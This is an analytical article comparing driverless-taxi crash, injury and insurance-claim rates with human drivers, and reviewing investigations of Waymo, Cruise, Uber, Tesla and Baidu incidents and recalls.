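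The choice of area matters about as much. Waymo drove mainly within San Francisco County, but the IIHS benchmark covers the whole urban area, including Oakland. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023), an early study by Waymo's researchers, gives figures for the county. In 2022 the county accounted for about a tenth of the area's driving on ordinary roads but nearly a third of its injury crashes. Its rate for all police-reported crashes was 5.86 per million miles. Compared with that rate, the 25 crashes that IIHS counted would represent a 73% reduction, similar to the reductions in Phoenix and Los Angeles.

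Waymo then makes two further corrections to the human injury rate, for unreported crashes and for the streets where its cars drive.

| Difference | Change to the calculation | Effect on Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | IIHS data, injury crashes only | 35% becomes 75% |
| Area | IIHS data, compared with the county | 35% becomes 73% |
| Unreported crashes | Remove Waymo's correction | 90% becomes 85% |
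| Choice of streets | Remove Waymo's weighting | 90% becomes 86% |

These effects overlap, so they cannot be added together. One difference makes Waymo look worse, because the Hub counts any reported injury, including some that IIHS would exclude. This gives Waymo about 0.7 injury crashes per million miles in the city, twice the IIHS figure. But the Hub's human benchmark is more than five times the IIHS one, which outweighs the increase in Waymo's rate.

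The different study periods explain little of the difference in results. The IIHS data ended in 2024, after 16 million miles in San Francisco, and Waymo had driven 53.5 million miles there by the end of 2025. But Kusano and colleagues had already reported 90% fewer injury crashes in the city by October 2023, based on a single crash.

The county is the better comparison because the cars drove there. IIHS used the wider area because federal mileage figures cover it directly, and Teoh and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch. Reasonable estimates for the city are therefore around 70% fewer reportable crashes and 80% to 90% fewer injury crashes. The 80% figure leaves out both of Waymo's corrections.

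### What insurance claims add

Crash counts include crashes that the self-driving car didn't cause, such as when another driver hits it at a red light. Liability insurance claims better indicate who was responsible, because the insurer normally pays when its customer has caused damage or injury to someone else. Claims can also include crashes that nobody reported to the police.

*Do autonomous vehicles outperform latest-generation human-driven vehicles?* (2024), a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, compares insurance claims from 25.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with a human baseline. Swiss Re based the baseline on more than 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles, adjusted to the zip codes where Waymo operated. Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for injury, compared with about 78 and 26 expected for human drivers over the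 same distance.

The researchers also compared Waymo with recent cars that have modern driver assistance. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insuring driverless fleets, summarises both comparisons. The intervals below are approximate. They are based on the small number of Waymo claims and account only for chance.

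| Human drivers compared | Property damage claims | Injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| All insured drivers | 88% fewer (78% to 95%) | 92% fewer (72% to 99%) |
| Drivers of recent models | 86% fewer (73% to 94%) | 90% fewer (64% to 99%) |

The claims fit the IIHS results. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main cause of 10 of its 64 crashes, a rate of 0.2 per million miles. If human drivers are the main cause of half the crashes they are in, their rate is about 2 per million miles, and Waymo's is 90% lower.

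This study is less independent than the IIHS one, since four of its six authors worked for Waymo. Swiss Re's involvement is still valuable because an insurer has its own reasons to price risk correctly.

Claims have other weaknesses as evidence. People can file injury claims long after a crash, so a recent record may be incomplete. Waymo can use its cars' detailed recordings to contest weak claims that an ordinary driver might be unable to disprove. Matching by zip code is also imprecise, because people drive outside the area where they live. If a Waymo stops abruptly and the driver behind hits it, that driver's insurer will usually pay, even if the stop was unnecessary.

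### The estimate that Waymo crashes more than people

Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University, has reached the opposite conclusion from IIHS. Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025) reported her estimates for California from December 2021 to November 2023. She estimated that Waymo had about 1,000 crashes per 100 million miles, compared with 224 for average drivers and nearly 1,400 for ride-hailing drivers. Her estimates for Cruise and Zoox were as high as 3,000 and 4,000. She said Waymo was at best on a par with ride-hailing drivers, whom she considered four to six times as dangerous as average drivers.

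Kusano and colleagues had already replied to an earlier paper in which she found Waymo's crash rate to be four times the human rate. They could reproduce her result by dividing the 16.5 crashes of any kind that Waymo reported per million miles in San Francisco by the national rate of 4.1 police-reported crashes. Only the Waymo figure includes bumps at walking pace. When they counted only Waymo crashes with a police report and used the human rate for San Francisco, Waymo's crash rate was 71% lower than that of human drivers. That result was based on three crashes, with an interval from 5% to 95%, but the IIHS study has since supported it with data from far more miles.

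Their objection is right, and it applies to the 2025 estimates too if those also compare company reports with police records. It may also explain why ride-hailing drivers look so dangerous, since their figures come from company reports to California's regulator, which probably include many minor crashes. Kusano and colleagues cite a rate of 15.5 crashes per million miles for ride-hailing drivers from *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, close to Waymo's 14.1.

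Waymo's researchers could not show that its cars had fewer minor crashes than human drivers. After they adjusted the human rate in San Francisco for unreported crashes, Waymo's rate was still 57% higher, a difference just short of statistical significance. But Waymo's rate was 70% lower than the rate in a study that recorded ride-hailing drivers with cameras and sensors. The two human benchmarks were 10.5 and 64.9 crashes per million miles, so the human rate of minor crashes is too uncertain to settle the question. Kusano and colleagues called this part of their results inconclusive.

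Cummings considers the causes of the crashes more informative than the rates. In nearly half of the more than 200 crashes she studied, another vehicle rear-ended the driverless car, about twice the share among human drivers. She attributes many of these to "phantom braking", in which a car brakes hard for something that is not there. This is a particular concern for trucks, which could jackknife if they braked this way at motorway speed.

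The IIHS data do not show the same pattern in Waymo's more serious crashes. Rear-end collisions of either kind made up 30% of Waymo's reportable crashes and 31% of human drivers'. Cummings's finding may still hold for minor bumps, or for Cruise and Zoox, whose crashes she included. The companies could help settle this by publishing, for each rear-end collision, how hard the car braked and what its software had detected.

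Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) compared 2,100 crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance with 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles in similar conditions. According to Jang's summary, crashes of automated vehicles were less likely in most situations but 5.25 times as likely at dawn or dusk and about twice as likely during turns. Because the study includes driver assistance, it is weak evidence about driverless taxis. Still, its results suggest that mileage-based studies should examine turns and low-light periods separately. IIHS could not isolate dawn and dusk because it grouped them with daylight.

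### Deaths, seat belts and extra traffic

Some of the doubts that Zipper collected concern deaths, which these studies barely measure. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that Waymo had two fatal crashes in the 127 million miles it had then reported, a worse rate than the American average. As Waymo has added miles, its rate has since fallen below the average. Koopman has estimated that a clear conclusion about deaths would take about 2 billion miles.

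Liu suspects that passengers in driverless taxis are less likely to wear seat belts, which could make a given crash deadlier. In the IIHS data, five of the 33 occupied Waymo cars carried at least one unbelted person. That is enough to take the idea seriously, but too few cars to measure any effect on deaths.

Koopman's broader objection is that deaths per person matter more than deaths per mile, because convenient taxis may lead people to travel more by car. Based on the IIHS rates, a Waymo that drives half its miles empty has 2.56 reportable crashes per million passenger-carrying miles, compared with 4.06 for a person driving the same trips. By this rough estimate, total crashes would rise if more than about 37% of those passenger-carrying miles replaced walking, public transport or staying at home. Teoh and colleagues leave the effect of robotaxis on total driving to future research.

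## Crash reports without mileage: Tesla and others

The IIHS researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because, according to IIHS, no other company volunteered its driverless mileage. NHTSA has the other companies' crash reports, but a crash rate can't be calculated from those without mileage. Ten crashes would be an excellent record over 100 million miles but a terrible one over 100,000. Journalists and investors nevertheless often compare companies by counting crash reports.

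### Why companies report crashes but not miles

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* does not require companies to disclose how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. NHTSA uses the crash reports to look for defects, and one alarming crash can justify an investigation regardless of the fleet's mileage.

IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA in April 2026 to collect monthly mileage, and NHTSA declined in May. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning mechanism not meant for comparing technologies, and argues that adding mileage would change the order's focus and reporting burden. NHTSA can still ask for mileage once it is investigating a company.

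The argument that reporting mileage is a burden is reasonable for driver assistance, since many manufacturers cannot track how far customers drive with it switched on. It is weak for robotaxis, because their operators already know where every car has been. Reporting a monthly mileage total for each city would be little work compared with the 9,574 crash reports and updates that NHTSA expects each year.

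Tesla has three crash records, each covering a different combination of software and people. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of the company, tallies the counts below from federal reports.

| Tesla record | Reported crashes | Miles | Who might prevent a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance in customers' cars | About 950 that opened an airbag, January to September 2026 | Billions, with no exact total for the same months | The driver |
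| Robotaxis with a monitor | 19 since July 2025 | No separate total | An employee in the car |
| Robotaxis with no employee aboard | 24, May to September 2026 | Nearly 2 million by the end of September | Remote staff, once the car has almost stopped |

Adding these counts together would be misleading, partly because the reporting rules differ. A robotaxi crash can be reportable even if the car only hits a chain barrier. A crash involving a customer's car using driver assistance is reportable only if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag opens, or the car hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user.

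### Supervised driving in customers' cars

Tesla publishes how far its customers drive per crash with driver assistance on. Fortune (2026) reported a figure of 6.36 million miles for the third quarter of 2025. TechRadar's *Tesla hails the arrival of its first Cybercab* gives the North American average as one major collision every 699,000 miles, so Tesla's customers seem to go nine times as far. Tesla makes a similar claim for Full Self-Driving (FSD), its most advanced driver assistance.

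The federal reports are roughly consistent with Tesla's figure. At one crash per 6.36 million miles, 950 crashes in nine months would mean about 6 billion miles. An average of about 1.4 million customers had FSD over that period, so that works out to about 480 miles a month each, which is believable. The comparison is rough because some of those customers live abroad and some of the crashes involved Autopilot, Tesla's older system.

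The comparison with average drivers is less sound. Motorhead, citing Tesla's safety reports, puts the highway share of FSD miles at 58%, and crashes are rarer on highways. If people crash three times as often per mile on other roads and do a third of their driving on highways, their crash rate would be 21% lower on FSD's mix of roads. Tesla's ninefold advantage would then shrink to about sevenfold. The same ninefold advantage for a system used only on highways would shrink to about fourfold.

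Tesla's cars are also newer than average, and nearly all have automatic emergency braking. In the Swiss Re study, drivers of recent models had up to a fifth fewer claims than drivers in general. Lowering the benchmark by another fifth would reduce Tesla's advantage to a factor of a little under six.

The definition of a crash matters even more. Tesla's published method counts crashes in which an airbag or a similar restraint deployed. American police record about one crashed vehicle for every 300,000 miles driven, but in many of those crashes no airbag deploys. Using that figure as the benchmark would inflate Tesla's advantage to a factor of 21. Tesla also counts a crash only if the system was on within five seconds of the impact, while the federal limit is 30 seconds. If a driver takes over in a bad situation and crashes ten seconds later, Tesla's statistic excludes the crash.

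None of these corrections removes the driver's effect. If drivers caught 99 of every 100 mistakes that would have caused a crash, a system that would crash every 60,000 miles on its own would crash every 6 million miles under supervision. Tesla's figure is therefore evidence about FSD with attentive drivers and cannot establish that the car would be safe without them. A count of takeovers that prevented a crash would be much better evidence.

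Airbag crashes rose by about 170% in a year, while the number of customers with FSD rose by 67%. Customers may also be using the system for more of their driving, which could explain some of the difference. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found further deaths in partly redacted federal files. Comparing Tesla's totals with other manufacturers' would be unfair, because a company whose cars automatically transmit crash data learns of more crashes than one that waits for customers to call.

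### Robotaxis with a monitor

For most of a year, Tesla withheld the description of every robotaxi crash as confidential business information, which NHTSA's rules allow. It was the only operator to do so, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*. In May 2026, Tesla released all 17 descriptions. Electrek concluded that most of the crashes were not the system's fault, though a few were concerning. EVwire, which collected the descriptions, put the average speed at 5.9 miles per hour. In several cases, a scooter, bus or other vehicle hit a stationary Tesla.

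By then, harsher assessments of Tesla's taxis had spread. TechSpot reported nine crashes in about 500,000 miles, and Fortune later reported 14 in an estimated 800,000, or one every 57,000 miles. TechRadar compared that rate with a human average of one minor collision every 229,000 miles and concluded that Tesla's taxis crashed four times as often as human drivers.

The mileage used in the calculation was a guess. According to VectorShift's summary of the earnings call, Tesla said in October 2025 that its Austin taxis had driven more than 250,000 miles and its Bay Area taxis a million. The Bay Area miles do not belong in the calculation because those cars had a driver at the wheel and, as Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) confirms, ran the supervised software.

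The comparison also mixed crashes serious enough for people to report to the police with lighter ones. In the IIHS sample, which included cars with a safety driver as well as driverless ones, only 22% of crashes were that serious. Applying that share to Tesla's 14 crashes gives about three, or 3.8 per million miles, close to the human rate of 4.06 in the IIHS study. Tesla's true share may be higher, because since June 2025 companies have not had to report some of the lightest contacts. Three crashes in 800,000 miles are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.8 to 11 per million miles, so these data don't show whether the monitored taxis crashed more often than people.

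### Robotaxis with no employee aboard

In July 2026 Tesla's AI chief claimed "zero notable incidents" in 380,000 unsupervised miles (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). The claim depends on what Tesla means by "notable", since Motorhead counted about six driverless crashes in May and June. Even if the claim is correct, under the zero-event rule the true rate could be as high as one notable incident every 127,000 miles.

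The best public mileage figure comes from Tesla's third-quarter results. Its taxis had driven nearly 3.2 million kilometres (about 2 million miles) without a driver by the end of September, according to 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*, a Chinese news report. Twenty-four crashes over that distance is one every 83,000 miles. Allowing for chance, the rate could be anywhere from one every 56,000 miles to one every 130,000.

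The newsletter Motorhead wrote that Tesla's driverless crashes "surged" from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, but mileage grew faster. If Tesla had driven about 450,000 driverless miles by the end of July, it had about 20 crashes per million miles up to then and about 10 per million in the next two months. The apparent improvement could be chance, but the figures do not support the newsletter's claim that the taxis became less safe.

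Injuries matter more, but Motorhead lists only one driverless crash that sent someone to hospital. It is probably the one in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, in which a taxi in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 miles per hour and a passenger later reported seeking medical care. Human drivers would have had three injury crashes over the same distance, at the rate of about 1.5 per million miles implied by the IIHS study, so two more would have put Tesla level with them. If the pothole crash is excluded because few drivers would report one to the police, Tesla has had no injury crashes, but it has driven only just far enough for that to suggest that its rate is no higher than the human one.

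Fleet size does not show how far the cars have driven. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) estimates Tesla's robotaxi fleet at 1,000 vehicles. If all of them had been in driverless service since late July, each would have averaged about 23 miles a day, compared with 190 for a Waymo. Most were probably idle, in testing or still carrying an employee.

Headlines about the Cybercab, whose certification NHTSA is examining, again combine supervised and driverless crashes. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, counted eight crashes by November, but a person was supervising in four of them. The accounts disagree about injuries. Loynds describes a crash at 5 miles per hour in Austin that led to hospital treatment, while Webtekno reports in *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* that both reported injuries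 happened during high-speed runs with a test driver. If Webtekno is right, neither injury belongs in the driverless record.

### One crash count, two verdicts

The figure of 2 million miles may leave out the miles Tesla's taxis drive empty. In July Tesla described its total as miles travelled by paying customers, according to The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*. The federal reports include crashes on empty miles too. If the September figure covers only miles with passengers, and Tesla's cars are empty about half the time, as Waymo's are in California, the cars drove about 4 million miles in total.

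Waymo's researchers estimated that human drivers in San Francisco have 10.5 crashes per million miles, a benchmark that includes minor crashes and allows for unreported ones.

| | If Tesla drove 2 million miles | If Tesla drove 4 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per million miles | 12 | 6 |
| 95% interval | 7.7 to 17.9 | 3.8 to 8.9 |
| Compared with human drivers | 14% more | 43% fewer |

The same 24 crashes make Tesla look slightly worse than human drivers or clearly better, depending on which mileage figure is used. The human benchmark is uncertain too. Tesla would be worse at either mileage if compared with TechRadar's figure of one minor collision every 229,000 miles. Tesla could settle the mileage question by publishing all its driverless miles, with and without passengers, for each city and month.

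### Crashes under remote driving

By the end of September 2026, Tesla staff had crashed five robotaxis while driving them remotely, according to Motorhead's reading of the federal reports. *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (O'Kane, 2026) reported the earliest two, both in Austin, after Tesla released its crash descriptions.

Electrek (2026) described two crashes under remote control. In July 2025 a taxi would not move forward and its monitor asked for help. The remote driver accelerated, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 miles per hour. In January 2026 another remote driver hit a construction barricade at 9 miles per hour. The next crash was in Houston, where a taxi had stopped on a dead-end street. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reported that the remote driver steered it onto a grassy slope and into a tree stump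 at 2 miles per hour.

All three speeds are within the 10 miles per hour limit that Tesla described to Senator Markey, and that limit made the crashes mild.

Loynds wrote that every takeover in the crash reports ended in a collision, but this is inevitable because takeovers that go well do not produce crash reports. Tesla does not disclose the total number of takeovers, so the crash rate per takeover is unknown. Five crashes in 50 takeovers would be alarming, while five in 5,000 would suggest that remote driving is a minor problem.

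The federal data also make these crashes hard to find. Tesla reported its automated system as engaged in all five, and in two, only the written description shows that a person was driving. Anyone who counted crashes from the data fields alone would attribute both to the software. IIHS has asked NHTSA to add separate codes for remote driving and remote assistance. Motorhead found no remote driving in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, which fits what those companies told Markey.

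### Zoox and the Chinese companies

IIHS counted 10 Zoox crashes from 2021 to 2024 that people would have reported to the police, though the count may include crashes of cars with a safety driver. Human drivers would have had 10 such crashes in about 2.5 million miles at the study's average rate, or in about 4.2 million at the lower San Francisco rate. Without Zoox's mileage, we can't tell whether it drove far enough to beat either rate. Even with the mileage, the comparison would be weak evidence about Zoox's current service, because the data end before its public service began.

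For Baidu, outsiders can estimate the mileage but have no list of crashes to set against it. If each of its 3.1 million driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025 required 8 miles of driving, as Waymo's do when empty miles are included, its cars covered about 25 million miles in three months. Even half that distance would be enough to calculate a reliable injury rate. But NHTSA's order covers only American roads, so its data include none of Baidu's crashes in China.

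Even the driverless mileage of Pony.ai and WeRide is unclear, because their published fleet sizes include cars with an employee aboard. A claim by any of these companies that its cars had caused no serious injuries would be useful only if it defined "serious", gave the driverless distance and included crashes that other drivers caused. Comparing the cars with human drivers would also require human crash rates from the same Chinese cities. American rates would be a poor substitute because traffic and police reporting differ.

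## What investigations of single incidents show

A crash rate measures how often a fleet crashes, but not why. By investigating a single incident, investigators can find the cause and work out whether the rest of the fleet has the same fault. Sometimes they find a hazard that has not yet hurt anyone, or discover that a company withheld information. They can't produce a crash rate, because nobody investigates the millions of trips without incident.

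Two federal agencies conduct most of these investigations in the United States. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines the probable cause of an accident and makes nonbinding recommendations. NHTSA looks for safety defects and can force a recall. Robotaxi recalls seldom require taking cars to a workshop, because the company can send them new software or keep them off certain roads. The company also files a report on the recall with NHTSA. Because the company writes this report, it is better evidence of what the company thinks went wrong than of whether the repair worked.

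### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Over the following year, its cars repeatedly drove into lanes that road crews had closed, even after two rounds of fixes. The spring incidents below come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The autumn incidents come from a later recall, which Rivers (2026) describes in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

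| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six drove past ramp closure signs into roadworks in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its response to closures |
| 18 May | Seven drove between cones into lanes under construction in the Bay Area | Waymo stopped freeway rides, recalled 3,871 cars and had updated them all by 29 June |
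| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed lanes | Waymo kept driving on freeways |
| 9 November | Three more incidents | California barred Waymo from freeways two days later |

The April and May incidents had different causes. In April, cars in Phoenix missed signs for closures that crews had planned in advance, and Waymo responded with operational measures, such as making its cars more aware of closures. Advance notice does little to help a car that misjudges the cones in front of it, as seven cars did in May. Waymo said the software in those cars had failed to recognise the roadworks, had given too much weight to avoiding another hazard, or both. Better sensors would not fix the second fault, which requires changing how the software weighs hazards.

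The June software dealt with both possibilities. It recognized construction zones better, ranked them above other freeway hazards and slowed the car when it might already be inside one. Waymo also gave its remote staff more scope to help a car that had entered a closure. Waymo began returning cars to freeways on 25 June. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported at the end of July that rides were coming back.

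On 5 November three Waymos entered a closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another Waymo met a "traffic break" on Interstate 280, in which highway patrol cars put on their lights and weave slowly across every lane to hold back traffic, usually so that someone can clear debris or a crash ahead (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). The Waymo tried to pass the patrol cars and briefly drove onto the shoulder. An officer had to swerve in front of it, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Hogan was confused by his first traffic break, but he stayed behind the police because their swerving made it clear that drivers should not overtake, which no sign or lane marking conveys.

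California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". Its order took effect on 11 November and covers testing as well as rides. The public learned of it only six days later, from a newspaper (Popa, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, 2026). Waymo then said it had paused freeway rides in all its freeway markets, which were Phoenix, Miami, Austin and two in California (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). The restriction lasts until Waymo shows the DMV that its corrective action works, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. As of 30 November, Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars over the closures and had no remedy except to keep them off freeways. It was still testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel.

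The June software may have made errors much rarer while still leaving too many for the people working behind the cones. Waymo has not published how many closures its cars handled correctly between July and November, so the failure rate is unknown. Eleven failures would be about one in 900 if the cars encountered 10,000 closures, and one in nine if they encountered 100.

None of the eleven autumn incidents caused a collision or an injury, so Waymo's crash comparison would not include them even if it covered freeways. Eleven incursions without a collision are only weak evidence that such incursions are safe. If each had a 24% chance of causing a collision, a run of eleven without one would still happen about one time in 20.

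At least 15 of the year's 24 incidents fell on three days. Shared software makes such clusters possible because every car running it can make the same mistake, such as following a badly placed row of cones into roadworks.

Potter reports that Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and that, in earlier disputes, the company cited its 95% reduction in serious crashes. That figure comes from surface streets, so it does not address the DMV's complaint.

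### Uber's fatal test drive

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's automated driving system, and an employee sat at the wheel. In a 2019 report, the NTSB reconstructed the crash from the car's data.

The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 107 metres away. At the car's speed of 43 miles per hour, hard braking can stop a car in under 30 metres. But the software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict that she was crossing the car's path. Uber's engineers had not designed the software to account for pedestrians away from a marked crossing.

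Two further decisions by Uber removed the last chances to brake. Uber had added a one-second delay before any emergency manoeuvre, to prevent needless hard stops. The system detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, so the delay left only 0.2 seconds. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own automatic braking while its system was driving. Volvo later ran 20 simulations of the crash with that braking active, and in 17 of them the car did not hit the pedestrian.

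That left the braking to the employee, who was looking at a phone. The NTSB named this inattention as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its test drivers as among the contributing factors. When Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December, it had removed the delay, kept Volvo's automatic braking on and put two employees in each car. It sold its self-driving business to Aurora two years later.

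The crash undermines the idea that an employee at the wheel makes an immature system safe. People find it harder to keep watching as the system's routine driving improves. The crash is poor evidence about today's driverless taxis, because they use different software.

### What Cruise left out

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact. The taxi was supposed to pull over after a side impact, so it set off again and dragged her about 20 feet, trapped underneath.

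A Level 4 car should normally pull over after a minor collision. Here the system did so based on an incorrect estimate of where the woman was. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so they would stay put after such a crash. It estimated that, without the change, a similar collision could happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver by then, so a study of their crash rate would probably have missed the fault that a single investigation found.

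The company's conduct afterwards did it more damage. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise also hired, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met regulators the next day. Staff planned to play the full video without explaining it. Connection problems interrupted the playback in some meetings, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA also omitted it. California took away both of Cruise's driverless permits, according to a California State Assembly paper. Cruise later paid NHTSA $1.5 million, and paid a further $500,000 after admitting to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report.

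The omission also matters for other evidence, including the IIHS study, which relied on the companies' own descriptions. Cruise's first description made this crash seem much milder than it was. Nothing suggests that Waymo's descriptions leave out similar facts, but Cruise's looked complete until regulators obtained the rest of the video.

### School buses and a recall that did not hold

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a media report about a Waymo in Georgia. The car had come out of a side street beside a stopped bus and driven across in front of it.

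Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) shows how two features that each make sense can together cause a fault. The system had long been designed to move out of the way of priority vehicles such as buses. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the system predicted what other road users would do next. After that, a Waymo that had correctly stopped for a school bus could treat itself as holding up the bus and drive on.

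Waymo found the first known case on 22 September through its own monitoring and traced the cause in October. It sent the repair to 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November. It linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, none involving a collision. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses.

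The Austin school district disagreed. Its lawyers counted 19 illegal passes, and Wessling reported for The Robot Report that a student was still in the road during one of them. Five of them happened in November, after Waymo had told the district about an update. The district wanted Waymo to keep its cars away from schools during pick-up and drop-off, and NHTSA wrote to ask the company whether it had.

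The five November cases do not settle whether the repair worked, because cars were still receiving it until the 17th. The passes in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026 are better evidence because they happened two months after the last car received the software. The NTSB is investigating both, the second of which involved a bus on a special-needs route. In the first, a remote agent wrongly told the car that the bus was not signalling, an error that no change to the rule about blocking buses could have prevented. The recall may well have removed the fault that Waymo identified while leaving other ways for its cars to make the same mistake.

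In November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether the recall had failed. Most of the violations it is investigating occurred after Waymo said the remedy was in place, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

Waymo's comparison with people is plausible, since bus drivers' reports suggest that Americans illegally pass stopped school buses tens of millions of times a year. But testing it requires knowing how many stopped buses Waymo's cars met and how many they passed, and Waymo has published neither number. An Austin school police official told the television station KXAN that 98% of drivers who receive one citation never get another, and that Waymo did not seem to be learning in the same way. That comparison is harsh on Waymo, because one cited driver may meet a stopped bus a few times a month, while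 the fleet meets them all day. Still, parents were entitled to expect Waymo to stop illegally passing school buses after 12 citations.

### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. By Waymo's account, the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact, and the child stood up and walked to the pavement with minor injuries. Waymo said that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour. An impact at that speed has more than five times the energy of one at 6 miles per hour.

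The model is a fair test of reactions, because the human and the Waymo approach at the same speed and respond to the same child, but not of whether 17 miles per hour was too fast. If the Waymo had braked equally hard over the same distance from just under 16 miles per hour, it would have stopped in time. A careful driver who sees double-parked cars outside a school at drop-off might well drive slower than that.

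NHTSA is therefore looking at whether the car was cautious enough for a school at drop-off time, and the NTSB has opened its own investigation. Neither had published a conclusion by late November. The two views of the crash could both be right, because a car can react faster than any person and still approach a school less cautiously than a good driver would. Even a large reduction in pedestrian injuries involving Waymo's cars would not show whether they slow down enough outside schools, because drop-off accounts for so few of their miles.

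### Fleets that stop in the road

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Waymos stopped at dead traffic lights and blocked junctions, and the company suspended its service that evening. This happened because there were too few remote agents to handle requests from so many cars at once. A test with a single car at a dead light would not have revealed the shortage.

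Waymo said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dead traffic lights that day without trouble. The claim is believable and compatible with the chaos that residents filmed. If the cars had failed at only 2% of another 7,000 lights, 140 of them would have been stopped in junctions. Waymo has since made changes to reduce requests for help, but only another large outage will properly test them.

Other failures have also stopped many cars at once. In June 2022 nearly 60 Cruise cars halted across San Francisco after losing contact with a company server. On 31 March 2026 about a hundred of Baidu's Apollo Go taxis stopped on roads in Wuhan, and some passengers were stuck for more than an hour. Local police attributed the stoppage to a system failure. Employing more human agents might not have helped in Wuhan, because the technology itself seems to have failed. During San Francisco's power cut, the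 cars could still drive but were waiting for agents.

Stopped cars are most dangerous when they are in the way of emergency crews. By August 2023 San Francisco's fire department had logged 55 cases that year in which driverless cars interfered with its work. In comments on California's new rules, SFMTA, the city's transport agency, described firefighters who arrived at an overturned vehicle with injured people inside and found several driverless cars stopped close to it. Firefighters can wave at a human driver or knock on the window, but with an empty car they have to reach the company. During the power cut, officials complained of long waits on Waymo's line for emergency services. California now requires companies to answer such calls within 30 seconds, and emergency officials can order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California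 DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

Crash statistics miss nearly all of this harm because a car can delay an ambulance without hitting anything. The fire department's log is the best record available, but there is no comparable log for human drivers, because crews do not usually write a report when one fails to pull over. The log can therefore show that the problem is real, but not that driverless cars are worse than human drivers.

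### Rare cases and fleet-wide fixes

Waymo's defenders fairly complain that a car filmed behaving oddly gets more attention than all the company's other rides that week, while human drivers do the same things with less publicity. Crashes in American roadworks kill roughly 900 people a year, and almost all of these crashes involve ordinary cars. A reader who learned about driverless taxis only from investigations would think them far more dangerous than the injury data suggest.

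Selective evidence is a problem for estimating how often incidents happen, but much less so for finding their causes. NHTSA began its school-bus investigation because of a single news report, yet the investigation found a software fault in more than 3,000 cars and a pattern of violations that continued after the repair.

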